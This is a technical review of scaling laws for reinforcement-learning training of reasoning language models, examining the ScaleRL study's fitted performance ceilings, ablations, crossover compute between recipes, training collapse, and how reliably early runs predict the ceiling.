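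Khatri and colleagues are inconsistent about how PipelineRL affects the ceiling. In the abstract and main text, they describe the ceilings as similar and say PipelineRL is more efficient because it reduces idle time. In an appendix, they write that it also changes the ceiling because it trains on fresher attempts, and they call the choice one of the most consequential in RL. The abstract of the version ICLR published in 2026 and the slides for the conference talk still list the off-policy algorithm among the choices that mainly affect efficiency. The leave-one-out runs support that view, since going back to PPO-off-policy-8 left the ceiling within the margin of error.

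Idle time may not be the whole explanation. Doing the same work in half the GPU-hours would halve $C_{\text{mid}}$ but leave $B$ unchanged, because the curve keeps its shape on a logarithmic axis. But the team reported a higher $B$. Fresher attempts could account for that, as could fitting the curve to a short run, where a change in $B$ can offset a change in $C_{\text{mid}}$.

### Problems that no longer teach anything

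Problems that the model always solves or never solves give no training signal under GRPO, but the baseline still counted them when it averaged the loss over the batch. If 20 of the 48 problems in a batch give no signal, dividing by 48 instead of 28 shrinks the contribution of each remaining problem by 42%. Zero-variance filtering leaves the problems without signal out of the average. DAPO's original recipe also replaces them with new ones until the batch is full, while ScaleRL keeps the smaller batch. Filtering gave a higher ceiling in the first stage.

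A related change, called No-Positive-Resampling, permanently removes training problems that have become easy for the model, because they usually stay easy and further attempts at them waste compute. The team tracked the pass rate on each problem and removed any that reached 90%, which in a single group of 16 means at least 15 correct answers. This also gave a higher ceiling than sampling every problem throughout training.

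Two smaller choices concern how to combine attempts. GRPO averages the loss within each attempt first, so a token in a 10,000-token answer counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token answer. Averaging by problem gives every token in a problem's 16 attempts the same weight, and this had the highest ceiling of the three methods the team compared. They also tried dividing the advantages by each problem's standard deviation, dividing them by the whole batch's, and not dividing them at all. The results were similar, which suggests that the bias in GRPO's division matters less at this scale than its critics feared. The team chose the batch version, which was slightly better.

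The abstract lists the averaging method and the data curriculum (which problems the model sees, and when) as barely changing the ceiling. This contradicts the first-stage results but agrees with the leave-one-out runs, which were longer.

### The combined recipe

ScaleRL puts the winning options together.

| Choice | Baseline | ScaleRL | First-stage result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating and training | Alternating | PipelineRL, up to 8 updates apart | More efficient, similar ceiling |
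| Loss | DAPO | CISPO | Much higher ceiling |
| Output layer | Lower precision | 32-bit | Ceiling up from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Averaging the loss | By attempt | By problem | Higher ceiling |
| Scaling the advantages | By problem | By batch | Little difference |
| Problems with no variance | Kept | Dropped from the batch | Higher ceiling |
| Problems solved 90% of the time | Kept | Retired | Higher ceiling |
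| Overlong reasoning | Interrupted | Interrupted | No comparison at this stage |

The leave-one-out runs then started from the full recipe and changed one component in each of seven variants. One variant went back to alternating phases, one to the DAPO loss and one to the less precise output layer. One averaged by attempt, one scaled advantages by problem and one kept the zero-variance problems. The last replaced the interruptions with a penalty for long answers.

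All seven had ceilings within 0.02 of each other, which is about how far separate runs of the same recipe may differ. Going back to DAPO or to the less precise output layer had lowered the ceiling a great deal in the first stage, but now neither made a clear difference to it.

With the ceilings so close, the team looked for differences in efficiency. They set $A$ to the average ceiling of all the runs and fitted the curves again. Rearranging the sigmoid gives

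$$\frac{C_{\text{mid}}^{B}}{\dfrac{A - R_0}{R - R_0} - 1} = C^{B}$$

and plotting the left side against compute, with both axes logarithmic, turns each run into a straight line with slope $B$. ScaleRL with CISPO had a slope of 2.01, and with DAPO it had 1.77. To go from 10% of the gain to 90%, the CISPO version has to multiply its compute by about 9 and the DAPO version by about 12.

This comparison can mislead, because giving every run the same ceiling can make a small difference in ceiling look like a difference in efficiency. Suppose a recipe starts at 0.35 and has a true ceiling of 0.60, a midpoint of 2,500 GPU-hours and an exponent of 1.9. If a developer assumes a ceiling of 0.61 and estimates the exponent from the slope between 2,500 and 16,000 GPU-hours, the estimate is 1.47. An error of one percentage point in the ceiling therefore lowers the estimated exponent by 0.43, which is more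 than the 0.24 gap between CISPO and DAPO. Khatri and colleagues acknowledge that the error margin for $B$ is hard to estimate. They conclude only that, of two recipes with similar ceilings, the one with the higher refitted $B$ is at least as good.

### Why the gains overlap

The precision fix alone raised the fitted ceiling to 0.61. ScaleRL combines that fix with several other changes that had each raised the ceiling when the team tried them separately, but its fitted ceiling is 0.610, so the other changes did not add to the gain from the precision fix.

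The most likely reason is that some of these choices fix the same problem. Under DAPO, a 13% rounding error covers half the distance to the upper clipping limit, so tokens are wrongly dropped from the update. CISPO keeps those tokens, and the same error changes a token's weight by 13%. A recipe with CISPO therefore needs precise arithmetic less. Similarly, a recipe with precise arithmetic clips fewer tokens by mistake, so it loses less by using DAPO. Khatri and colleagues also report that the precision fix greatly helps GRPO and DAPO by reducing numerical instability, but makes little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model under ScaleRL.

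Leave-one-out runs are bad at detecting this kind of overlap. When either of two repairs is enough, each looks dispensable because the other is still in place when it is removed. Removing both could lower the ceiling again. Testing every pair of the seven choices would take 21 more runs and 336,000 GPU-hours, more than half of what the whole study used.

Instability is a second possible explanation. When training becomes unstable, the model stops improving early, and a curve fitted to its pass rate has a low ceiling. The baseline became unstable at about 3,500 GPU-hours, close to the end of its run. A change that only kept training stable for longer would then seem to raise the ceiling, but would have no such effect in a recipe that was already stable. Some of the first-stage ceilings may therefore reflect when a run became unstable rather than the best performance the recipe could reach.

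Pretraining researchers have met a similar problem with efficiency gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measured how much compute various improvements save in a small language model. Multiplying the separate savings predicted a 21.7-fold gain over an older type of network, but a model with all the improvements achieved only a 7.9-fold gain.

A developer should therefore test a new choice on the recipe it will be used in. A gain over plain GRPO may vanish in a stronger recipe, so the many published gains of this kind are weak evidence of what will help a well-tuned system.

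Khatri and colleagues still advise against returning the seemingly redundant choices to their defaults. The 32-bit output layer did improve results when they repeated one leave-one-out run on Llama-4 Scout, a much larger model. Scout is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token through only some of its sub-networks. With CISPO, developers also don't need to search for the right clipping limit. These are good reasons to keep both, but the evidence is thinner for the smaller components, which the team defends mainly for their combined effect on efficiency.

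### Later evidence on what moves the ceiling

*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports the idea that numerical mismatch can limit final performance, at least in mixture-of-experts models. The paper tested a correction that caps the ratio between the two programs' probabilities, with a tighter cap on tokens about which the model is confident. A small Qwen mixture-of-experts model averaged 30.99% on a set of benchmarks when trained without the correction, and 34.78% with the correction at its best settings. Capping every ratio at 1 lowered the average to 8.75%, so a badly chosen correction can be far worse than none. These are end-of-training scores, not fitted ceilings, so a recipe that only learns faster could produce the same pattern as one with a higher ceiling.

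The number of attempts per problem is harder to classify. Khatri and colleagues tried 8, 16, 24 and 32 while keeping the total batch the same, and the fitted ceilings were 0.585, 0.610, 0.590 and 0.595. These showed no steady trend, so they reasonably treated the choice as secondary. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compared 5 attempts with 64 on grade-school mathematics problems and found similar peaks. Five attempts used compute more efficiently early on, but 64 eventually caught up or moved slightly ahead.

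The *IsoCompute Playbook* tested a much wider range, from 8 to 2,048 attempts according to Wolfe. The best number of attempts rose with the compute budget before levelling off, on both easy and hard problems. A developer who chooses the number from short runs may therefore pick one that is too small for a long run. These results are largely compatible with those of Khatri and colleagues, who varied the number only fourfold and expected clearer differences with much larger batches.

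A more direct challenge comes from Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*, a review of more than 150 studies. It includes a ledger that assigns each type of choice to the ceiling or to efficiency:

| Choice | Main effect according to the ledger |
|---|---|
| Which problems to train on, and how to filter them | Ceiling |
| The environment in which the model works | Ceiling |
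| Updating the program that checks answers | Both |
| Loss, clipping and entropy (how varied the model's choices stay) | Efficiency |
| Reusing the same problems | Efficiency |
| How the model searches for answers | Efficiency |

The accompanying text also puts numerical precision in the efficiency group. This contradicts Khatri and colleagues' ICLR slides, which listed the loss function and the 32-bit output layer as the two choices that raise the ceiling.

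Li and colleagues ran no experiments, and they caution that their mixed evidence cannot establish which causes matter most. The text also names the search method as something that can move the ceiling, so the ledger is less settled than it looks. On loss and precision, though, their view agrees with the leave-one-out runs, while the slides agree with the first-stage runs. Both can be right, because a better loss can raise the ceiling of a recipe that clips useful tokens but only speed up learning in one that doesn't. A ledger with one entry per choice cannot show that the effect depends on the rest of the recipe.

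The claim about training problems is harder to check against the ablations because they all used the same set of mathematics problems. When the study appeared, Interconnects called this a major gap, along with the lack of guidance on choosing a starting model.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* provides some evidence on the second point. It fitted the same type of curve to ten RL runs that started from different versions of a 20-million-parameter model. The ceilings ranged from 0.12 to 0.47, and the loss at the end of pretraining accounted for 90% of the variation between them. This range is 35 percentage points, compared with 9 for the precision fix, though the two studies used different tests and very different models. The paper fitted ceilings only for its smallest models, because larger ones would have needed about ten times as much RL compute before their curves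 levelled off.

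## Ranking recipes whose curves cross

The recipe with the higher ceiling often learns more slowly, so the ranking depends on how long the run will last. The *crossover compute* is the amount of compute at which one recipe's curve overtakes another's.

### When two sigmoids cross

Suppose a fast recipe (1) and a slow recipe with a higher ceiling (2) start from the same model, so that they share $R_0$. Write $G_1 = A_1 - R_0$ and $G_2 = A_2 - R_0$ for their total gains. The curves meet where the gains made so far are equal:

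$$\frac{G_1}{1 + (C_{\text{mid},1}/C)^{B_1}} = \frac{G_2}{1 + (C_{\text{mid},2}/C)^{B_2}}$$

At very high compute both denominators are close to 1 and the slow recipe is ahead. For the curves to cross, the fast recipe must lead somewhere earlier, which it can do through an earlier midpoint or a steeper rise beyond the midpoint. If the two exponents are equal, the crossover compute has an exact formula:

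$$C_\times = \left(\frac{G_1\,C_{\text{mid},2}^{B} - G_2\,C_{\text{mid},1}^{B}}{A_2 - A_1}\right)^{1/B}$$

A crossover exists only if the numerator is positive, meaning that the slow recipe's midpoint is late enough to outweigh its larger gain. The denominator is the difference between the ceilings. As it shrinks, the crossover moves towards infinite compute, so two recipes with nearly equal ceilings may cross far beyond any budget.

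If the exponents differ, the developer has to solve the equation numerically, and the curves may cross a second time at very low compute, where the curve with the smaller exponent is higher. The published curves for batches of 512 and 768 attempts have such a crossing well below 1,000 GPU-hours. The fits start at about 1,500 GPU-hours, so that crossing is only a by-product of the formula.

### Larger batches and longer answers

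Khatri and colleagues report two changes to ScaleRL that slowed learning and raised the ceiling:

| Run | $C_{\text{mid}}$ (GPU-hours) | $B$ | $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch of 768, answers up to 14,000 tokens | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| Batch of 2,048, answers up to 14,000 tokens | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
| Batch of 768, answers up to 32,000 tokens | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |

Each change raises the ceiling by 3.5 percentage points, more than the 2 points by which two runs of the same recipe might differ. Each also makes the midpoint come more than four times as late.

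The exponents for the two answer lengths are almost the same, so the exact formula is a good approximation. With $B$ = 1.9 and an assumed $R_0$ of 0.30, it gives a crossing at about 34,000 GPU-hours, after which the longer-answer run leads. The team saw the longer-answer run overtake the shorter-answer one, and the extended run followed its forecast. The longer-answer run probably started slowly in part because the training before RL left out worked solutions of more than 12,000 tokens, so the model had little practice with longer reasoning. The higher ceiling also has a lasting drawback if the finished model writes longer answers for its users, because those answers take more compute to generate.

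The effect of batch size depends on which test is used. On outside benchmarks, runs with smaller batches stopped improving early, even while their pass rate on held-out Polaris problems kept rising. The run with a batch of 2,048 did much better on those benchmarks at every stage, so a developer who cares mainly about them might see no crossover.

### The batch-size crossover worked through

The published parameters do not include $R_0$. If it is 0.30 for both batch sizes, the curves give these pass rates:

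| Compute (GPU-hours) | Batch of 768 | Batch of 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.518 | 0.353 |
| 10,000 | 0.589 | 0.460 |
| 16,000 | 0.601 | 0.527 |
| 38,000 | 0.608 | 0.608 |
| 50,000 | 0.609 | 0.621 |
| 100,000 | 0.610 | 0.637 |

At 4,000 GPU-hours, the smaller batch is ahead by more than 16 points. The larger batch catches up at about 38,000 GPU-hours, nearly ten times as much compute.

That figure depends heavily on the assumed starting point:

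| Assumed $R_0$ | Crossover compute (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 45,000 |
| 0.30 | 38,000 |
| 0.40 | 30,000 |
| 0.50 | 20,500 |

A higher $R_0$ leaves less total gain to make, so the same 3.5-point difference in ceiling is a larger part of it and the slow recipe catches up sooner. A developer can measure $R_0$, but the ceilings are harder to pin down. With $R_0$ at 0.30, lowering the larger batch's ceiling by 0.02 moves the crossover to about 63,000 GPU-hours, and raising it by 0.02 moves it to about 29,000. (In a real refit the midpoint would shift too, so these figures are rough.)

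### Why the larger batch is slower

Part of the delay seems to come from the hardware and software. The smaller batch uses about 1.5 GPU-hours per update and reaches its midpoint after about 1.3 million attempts. The larger batch uses about 13.5 GPU-hours per update and reaches its midpoint after about 1.7 million attempts. That is only about 27% more attempts, but over four times as many GPU-hours. The larger batch's answers were longer on average, which explains some of the extra GPU time per attempt. With different hardware or software, another team could find the crossover at a very different number of GPU-hours.

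The *learning rate*, which sets how far each update moves the model, may matter as well. A larger batch gives a less noisy estimate of which way to move, so the model can usually take a bigger step. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and raised the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. Runs with batches of 512 to 8,192 attempts followed nearly the same curve when plotted against the number of attempts, but runs with even larger batches fell behind. When the team doubled the batch from 1,024 without changing the learning rate, the model needed 67% more attempts to reach the same score.

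Khatri and colleagues list a single learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁷, for their RL set-up. If they used it for both batch sizes, the larger batch probably learned more slowly than necessary, because the square-root rule would have set its learning rate at about 8.2 × 10⁻⁷. Some of the gap in midpoints would then reflect poor tuning, and the curves might cross much earlier if the larger-batch run were retuned.

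Retuning does not always remove the penalty. *Two Clocks* (Li, Quan and colleagues, 2026) used the square-root rule on a 1.5-billion-parameter model but made eight updates from each batch of attempts, where Li, Wang and colleagues had made one. Raising the batch size from 512 to 1,536 attempts carried little penalty. At the middle of three learning rates, a batch of 4,096 needed 72% more attempts than a batch of 512 to reach 15% accuracy. It still finished higher, at 25.4%, while two runs with the smaller batch finished at 22.9% and 4.8%. One of those two runs failed late in training, so the difference in final accuracy does not simply reflect a lower ceiling for the smaller batch.

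### A collapse can look like a crossover

In a true crossover, both recipes keep improving and the early leader loses its place only because it slows down first, whereas in a collapse the leader's pass rate falls. The fitted sigmoid can only rise or level off, so it cannot predict a collapse, even when it fits the earlier data well.

Both patterns matter for the comparison that Khatri and colleagues made between ScaleRL and four recipes based on published work. They rebuilt each one for the same 8-billion-parameter model:

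| Recipe | Loss | Generating and training | Averaging the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | GRPO, clipping at 0.2 in both directions | Alternating | By attempt |
| DAPO | DAPO, clipping at 0.2 down and 0.26 up | Alternating | By problem |
| Magistral | DAPO | PipelineRL | By problem |
| MiniMax | CISPO, with a 32-bit output layer | Alternating | By problem |

ScaleRL had the highest fitted ceiling, 0.61, and used compute more efficiently than the others. The extended ScaleRL and MiniMax runs closely followed their forecasts. The GRPO run became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, so the recipe might never have reached its fitted ceiling.

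The comparison is useful but somewhat favours ScaleRL, because the team had chosen its components through tests on this model and these problems. The rebuilt recipes also differ from the originals. For example, DAPO normally replaces problems that give no training signal, but this left some GPUs idle. The team instead used a larger batch of 1,280 attempts for DAPO and MiniMax and dropped those problems without replacing them. DAPO still had more attempts left than the 768 in ScaleRL's batch.

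Khatri and colleagues linked the GRPO failure to *truncation*, which happens when an attempt reaches the length limit before giving a final answer. With a batch of 768, runs typically became unstable when 10% to 15% of attempts were truncated, and they did not recover without intervention. ScaleRL's truncation rate stayed below 5% for more than 90% of training. With a batch of 2,048, the rate occasionally approached 7%, but training remained stable. In the run with 32,000-token answers, it briefly rose to about 4% and then fell below 2%.

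Losing usable attempts is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Losing 15% of 768 attempts leaves about 650, and another ScaleRL run with batches of only 512 had a fitted ceiling of 0.605. Rising truncation may instead be a sign that answers are growing out of control, or it may do harm by removing mostly long attempts. In either case, truncation is easy to monitor, and a developer should distrust a forecast from a run whose truncation rate is climbing towards 10%.

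### Forecasting a collapse separately

Some collapses do follow a pattern of their own. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, trained small Llama models on attempts from an outdated copy of the model, and varied both the learning rate and how often they refreshed that copy. The highest stable learning rate was roughly inversely proportional to the number of updates between refreshes. Among the runs that collapsed, the number of updates before collapse was roughly inversely proportional to the learning rate:

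$$t_{\text{collapse}} \times \eta \approx \text{constant}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If a run collapses after 500 updates at a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶, the rule predicts a collapse after about 2,000 updates at 1 × 10⁻⁶, provided that the lower rate is still unstable. A developer could therefore run a few short tests at deliberately high rates and estimate how long an unstable recipe would last. The constant has to be measured again for each model and set-up.

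Given this pattern, a long period of smooth improvement is weaker evidence that a recipe is stable, because a lower learning rate may only delay the collapse until after the test ends. The recipes in the leave-one-out runs, for example, were stable up to 16,000 GPU-hours but could still collapse before 100,000.

*Two Clocks* found a weaker effect of learning rate. Without clipping, halving the rate made a run last about 56% to 65% longer, whereas Song and colleagues' rule predicts 100%. The number of attempts predicted failure better than the number of updates. A batch of 4,096 failed after 56 to 80 updates and a batch of 512 after 648, but both failed after roughly 30,000 to 50,000 attempts. Clipping made the small-batch runs last about twice as long and the large-batch runs about four times as long. A larger batch can therefore come out ahead in a long comparison because it fails later,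 even if a sigmoid fitted to the early data gives it no higher ceiling.

### Whether to put the ceiling first

Khatri and colleagues advise developers to first choose whatever raises the performance ceiling and then improve efficiency. This is sensible for a team looking for methods that will still work as budgets grow, but it can be bad advice for a particular run.

With $R_0$ at 0.30, the rule picks the batch of 2,048 at every budget. Compared with the batch of 768, this choice gains 2.7 percentage points at 100,000 GPU-hours but loses 7.4 points at 16,000 and about 17 at around 5,000. The gain can never exceed the 3.5-point difference between the ceilings, while the loss can be several times larger.

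A developer should instead compare the fitted curves at the planned budget and choose the recipe with the highest predicted pass rate. The choice matters little near the crossover. In this example, the pass rates for the two batch sizes differ by at most about 1.5 points between 30,000 and 50,000 GPU-hours, which is too little for the fits to distinguish reliably.

The *IsoCompute Playbook* used this approach to choose the number of attempts per problem. It fitted a sigmoid for each setting and, at each budget, took the setting whose curve was highest. On easy problems, the best number of attempts rose with the budget until it reached 512. Settings with fewer attempts improved faster at first but levelled off sooner, so ranking by ceiling alone would have missed the budgets at which they were best.

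Comparing predictions at a real budget also relies less on the part of the curve that is hardest to estimate. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted pretraining scaling laws to small models of two transformer designs that differ in where they place their normalisation layers. When they estimated the loss that no amount of scale removes separately for each design, the fits predicted that the design that was worse in every test would overtake the other far beyond the tested sizes. When they used one shared estimate, the predicted crossover disappeared. This example concerns pretraining loss rather than pass rate, but RL ceilings have the same weakness, since a distant crossover may depend on little more than how the developer fitted the curves.

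### Changing the recipe partway

A developer may be able to switch recipes partway through a run instead of choosing only one. *Two Clocks* started runs with batches of 512 attempts and switched to 4,096 or 8,192 after about 25,000 attempts. These runs did much better than runs that used the large batch throughout, and came close to runs with the best fixed batch size, 1,536. They also generated three-quarters of their attempts in large batches, which usually make better use of the hardware.

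The evidence on answer length is mixed. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a limit of 8,000 tokens, then 16,000, then 24,000. The 8,000-token stage at first lowered accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems, but the staged run eventually beat both a run that started at 16,000 and one that used 24,000 throughout, for the same GPU-hours. In the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), staged and full-length training reached the same final accuracy on that competition, about 60%, but the staged run took less training time.

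*K2-Think* (2025) reports the opposite result. Its model had already learned from worked solutions of up to 32,000 tokens, and cutting the length limit to 16,000 before restoring it made performance worse. The researchers suspected that the shorter limit disrupted reasoning patterns the model had learned. Starting short may therefore suit a model that hasn't yet learned long reasoning better than one that already uses it.

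Switching also makes forecasting harder. A curve fitted before the switch describes the old recipe, so the developer has to fit a new one to measurements taken after the switch. Some of those measurements will be unusable if performance dips or jumps just after the change.

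## Judging whether a fitted ceiling can be trusted

A forecast that one recipe will overtake another depends heavily on the fitted ceiling for each, and neither run has reached its ceiling when the developer makes the forecast. A fitted curve can pass through every measurement so far and still level off at the wrong value. Khatri and colleagues checked their fitted ceilings in several ways, and later work has added other tests.

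### Repeating a run and changing the window

Two runs of the same recipe never match exactly, partly because the model samples different answers each time. To measure this variation, Khatri and colleagues trained ScaleRL three times with its standard batch of 768. The fitted ceilings varied by at most 0.015 in either direction, which the team rounded up to an error margin of 0.02.

The ±0.015 margin is a little narrow for comparing recipes, because both ceilings are uncertain. If one run comes out 0.015 too high and another 0.015 too low, two runs of the same recipe differ by 0.03. Three runs also give only a rough estimate of the spread. The larger batch's advantage of 3.5 points (0.035) is still greater than 0.03, but only slightly.

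The margin also comes from 16,000-hour runs that had nearly levelled off, so it is probably too narrow for ceilings fitted to the much shorter first-stage runs.

Refitting the 100,000 GPU-hour run over four different windows gave ceilings between 0.645 and 0.655. But all four windows ended at 50,000 GPU-hours or later, and three differed only in where they began. Agreement among those three means the early measurements have little influence on the fit. Ending the window at 20,000 or 10,000 GPU-hours would have been a harder and more useful test, since the point of forecasting is to stop early.

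### How much the forecasts had left to predict

The team also forecast the later part of several runs from the earlier part, including a Llama-4 Scout run and all the repeated and leave-one-out runs. Each time, the later measurements stayed close to the forecast curve.

The published parameters make it possible to work out how demanding the tests were. The last two columns of this table assume a starting pass rate of 0.30 for every model:

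| Run | Forecast (GPU-hours) | Gain made at the start | Gain made at the end | Rise forecast by the sigmoid | Rise if the slope had not changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch of 2,048 | 50,000 to 100,000 | 93% | 98% | 1.6 points | 2.6 points |
| Scout | 16,000 to 45,000 | 90% | 98% | 3.3 points | 6.3 points |
| Standard ScaleRL | 8,000 to 16,000 | 90% | 97% | 2.2 points | 3.7 points |

The final column shows the pass rate if it had kept rising by the same amount with each doubling of compute. For the 100,000-hour run, this projection ends only one point above the sigmoid. A prediction of no further improvement would have been off by 1.6 points, which is less than the team's error margin for a ceiling.

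The 100,000-hour run is good evidence that ScaleRL stays stable and its curve keeps flattening, which is useful to a developer about to spend another 50,000 GPU-hours. It is weak evidence that fitting early data can find the ceiling. Scout's run was a better test of that, because it covered a 2.8-fold increase in compute and a straight line would have ended about three points too high.

The run with 32,000-token answers may have been harder still. Khatri and colleagues fitted its curve to the first half of the target budget. Their large runs lasted between 30,000 and 100,000 GPU-hours, so the forecast would have begun between 15,000 and 50,000. With a midpoint of 11,272 GPU-hours, the model would have made between 63% and 94% of its gain by then.

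Pretraining researchers have tried forecasting across much larger increases in compute than the factor of two or three covered by the RL forecasts. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models of up to 268 million. Training data grew in proportion to model size, so the largest model tested needed about 60 times the compute of the largest one in the fit.

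### Why early measurements cannot determine the ceiling

The difficulty with shorter runs comes from the equation itself. Multiplying the top and bottom of the sigmoid by $(C/C_{\text{mid}})^B$ gives

$$R - R_0 = (A - R_0)\,\frac{(C/C_{\text{mid}})^B}{1 + (C/C_{\text{mid}})^B}$$

When $C$ is well below the midpoint, $(C/C_{\text{mid}})^B$ is small and the denominator is close to 1. The curve is then approximately

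$$R - R_0 \approx \frac{A - R_0}{C_{\text{mid}}^{B}}\; C^{B}$$

The measurements determine $B$, which sets how quickly the rise accelerates, and the fraction in front of $C^B$. They cannot determine $A$ and $C_{\text{mid}}$ separately, because a change in the midpoint can offset any change in the total gain. With $B$ = 1.92, doubling the total gain and multiplying the midpoint by $2^{1/1.92}$, or about 1.43, leaves the early curve unchanged. A recipe that will gain 20 points with a midpoint of 10,000 GPU-hours starts out like one that will gain 40 points with a midpoint of 14,300.

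Suppose a developer had stopped the run with a batch size of 2,048 after 4,000 GPU-hours. The published curve for that run has a ceiling of 0.645 and a midpoint of 10,909. The table compares it with two other curves that match it at 1,500 and 4,000 GPU-hours, again assuming that $R_0$ is 0.30. One has a ceiling of 0.50, a midpoint of about 7,000 and an exponent of 1.82. The other has a ceiling of 1.00, a midpoint of about 18,600 and an exponent of 1.63.

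| Compute (GPU-hours) | Ceiling of 0.50 | Ceiling of 0.645 | Ceiling of 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.311 |
| 2,500 | 0.327 | 0.326 | 0.326 |
| 4,000 | 0.353 | 0.353 | 0.353 |
| 16,000 | 0.464 | 0.527 | 0.607 |
| 100,000 | 0.498 | 0.637 | 0.957 |

Between 1,500 and 4,000 GPU-hours, the three curves are never more than about 0.1 percentage points apart. A single measurement has a standard error of up to 0.4 points, so the developer could not tell a recipe that stalls at 50% from one that eventually solves everything. This run also produced a measurement only about every 1,350 GPU-hours, so the developer would have just one or two in that range.

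The fit might not look suspicious either. A curve with a ceiling of only 0.40 can also stay within 0.3 points of the published curve up to 4,000 GPU-hours. Its midpoint is about 3,800 GPU-hours, so the developer might conclude that the model had already made half its gain, when it had made only 15%.

Developers most need the method to find slow recipes with high ceilings, such as those with a larger batch or longer answers. But after 4,000 GPU-hours these recipes are far behind faster ones, and their fitted ceilings are too unreliable to justify keeping them.

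Lourie and colleagues found the same problem in pretraining. They fitted the law to separate samples of 128 runs at each of four model sizes. The resulting curves agreed near the data but gave widely different estimates of the loss that would remain at unlimited scale. The researchers advise against relying on such an estimate until the curve begins to level off, and recommend comparing models near the sizes tested.

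### How far a run has to go

The standard ScaleRL recipe has a published ceiling of 0.610. If $R_0$ is 0.30, a curve with a ceiling of 0.65 can match the published curve to within 0.35 percentage points between 1,500 and 4,000 GPU-hours. Seventeen measurements in that window would give a developer only weak evidence against the higher ceiling. A difference of about four points between two recipes' first-stage fitted ceilings is therefore doubtful, even when both runs are stable.

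By 8,000 GPU-hours, the model has made 90% of its gain. If the window is extended that far, a curve with a ceiling of 0.65 that passes through both ends is about 1.6 points too low in the middle, which would be easy to see in the data.

A reasonable rule is to trust a ceiling only when the run has covered about 90% of the fitted gain. This requires $9^{1/B}$ times the midpoint compute, where $B$ is the fitted exponent, or about three times the midpoint for an exponent of 1.92 and nine times for an exponent of 1. A recipe with a midpoint of 11,000 GPU-hours and an exponent near 1.9 would need roughly 34,000 GPU-hours. Forecasting would still save compute, since that is a third of a 100,000-hour run, but it is more than eight times the length of the team's first-stage tests.

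A fit must meet this rule to be trusted, but meeting it is not enough, because the fitted gain may be wrong. In the 4,000-hour example, the fit with a ceiling of 0.40 would put the model at 53% of the fitted gain. Noisier measurements or a temporary stall in the run could push that figure above 90%.

### A straight line can fit just as well

The most direct challenge to fitted ceilings comes from Cheng and colleagues, who compared the sigmoid with a rule that has no ceiling at all:

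$$R(C) = R_0 + B_{\text{lin}} \log(C/C_{\text{ref}})$$

Under this log-linear law, each doubling of compute adds the same number of points, set by $B_{\text{lin}}$. $C_{\text{ref}}$ is the compute at which the line equals the starting score. The law cannot hold forever, but it might hold beyond a developer's compute budget. The paper argues that the sigmoid's plateau usually appears only late in training, which most teams with limited compute cannot reach.

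Cheng and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO, one on 48,000 mathematics problems and the other on those plus 5,000 programming problems. Each step used 512 problems, with 16 attempts at each. They fitted both laws to the first 200 steps, using scores on two years of AIME problems, MATH500, LiveCodeBench and the planning test ACPBench. They then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the total compute.

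Within the first 200 steps, the sigmoid and the line were often almost indistinguishable. The sigmoid explained slightly more of the variation in seven of the ten fits, but the difference was never more than about four percentage points. The sigmoid has one more parameter than the line, so it should usually fit a little better.

The model trained only on mathematics then kept improving at a steady rate and followed the straight line more closely. The model trained on mathematics and code began to level off. The sigmoid predicted its later scores better on MATH500, AIME and ACPBench and on the average of all five tests, while the straight line increasingly overestimated them.

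A developer could not have relied on goodness of fit to choose a law. On the mathematics-only run, the sigmoid fitted the first 200 steps better than the straight line on four of the five tests, but the straight line gave the better forecast overall.

Both laws predicted average scores and mathematics scores reasonably well up to twice the fitted compute. They were less reliable for programming and planning, where individual scores varied more.

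The ceilings were much less reliable than the short forecasts. On the mathematics-only run, the fitted MATH500 ceiling reached the search limit of 1.0, as the LiveCodeBench ceiling did. The MATH500 midpoint was 4,170 GPU-hours, near the end of the fitting window. The run that included code had a fitted MATH500 ceiling of 0.904 and a midpoint of 590 GPU-hours.

The fitted mathematics ceiling is almost 10 points lower with the 5,000 added programming problems, more likely because one curve had started to bend and the other hadn't than because the added problems lowered the model's eventual score. At step 200, the model trained on both subjects was slightly ahead, with 88.3% against 87.4%. Cheng and colleagues caution that the fitted values describe the shapes of the curves and do not establish long-run ceilings.

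Their paper also includes a useful check, presented mainly as a test of the compute measure. They repeated every fit with training steps in place of GPU-hours. Steps took longer as answers grew, but the logarithm of GPU-hours was still almost a linear function of the logarithm of steps. If the relationship were exactly linear, switching measures would change $B$ and $C_{\text{mid}}$ but not the ceiling.

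| Run and test | Ceiling using GPU-hours | Ceiling using steps |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, AIME 2024 | 0.361 | 0.379 |
| Mathematics, ACPBench | 0.693 | 0.723 |
| Mathematics and code, MATH500 | 0.904 | 0.909 |
| Mathematics and code, AIME 2024 | 0.466 | 0.458 |
| Mathematics and code, LiveCodeBench | 0.485 | 0.380 |

Nine of the ten ceilings changed by three points or less between the two fits, including the two that were stuck at 1.0 both times. The LiveCodeBench ceiling for the second run dropped by more than 10 points. Both fits used the same scores, so the data evidently did not determine that ceiling.

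### Why both laws fit

The middle of a sigmoid is nearly straight when compute is on a logarithmic axis, so a straight line approximates it well there. With an exponent of 1.9, the tangent at the midpoint differs from the curve by no more than 2% of the total gain over roughly a threefold range of compute. For a total gain of 31 points, that is about 0.6 points.

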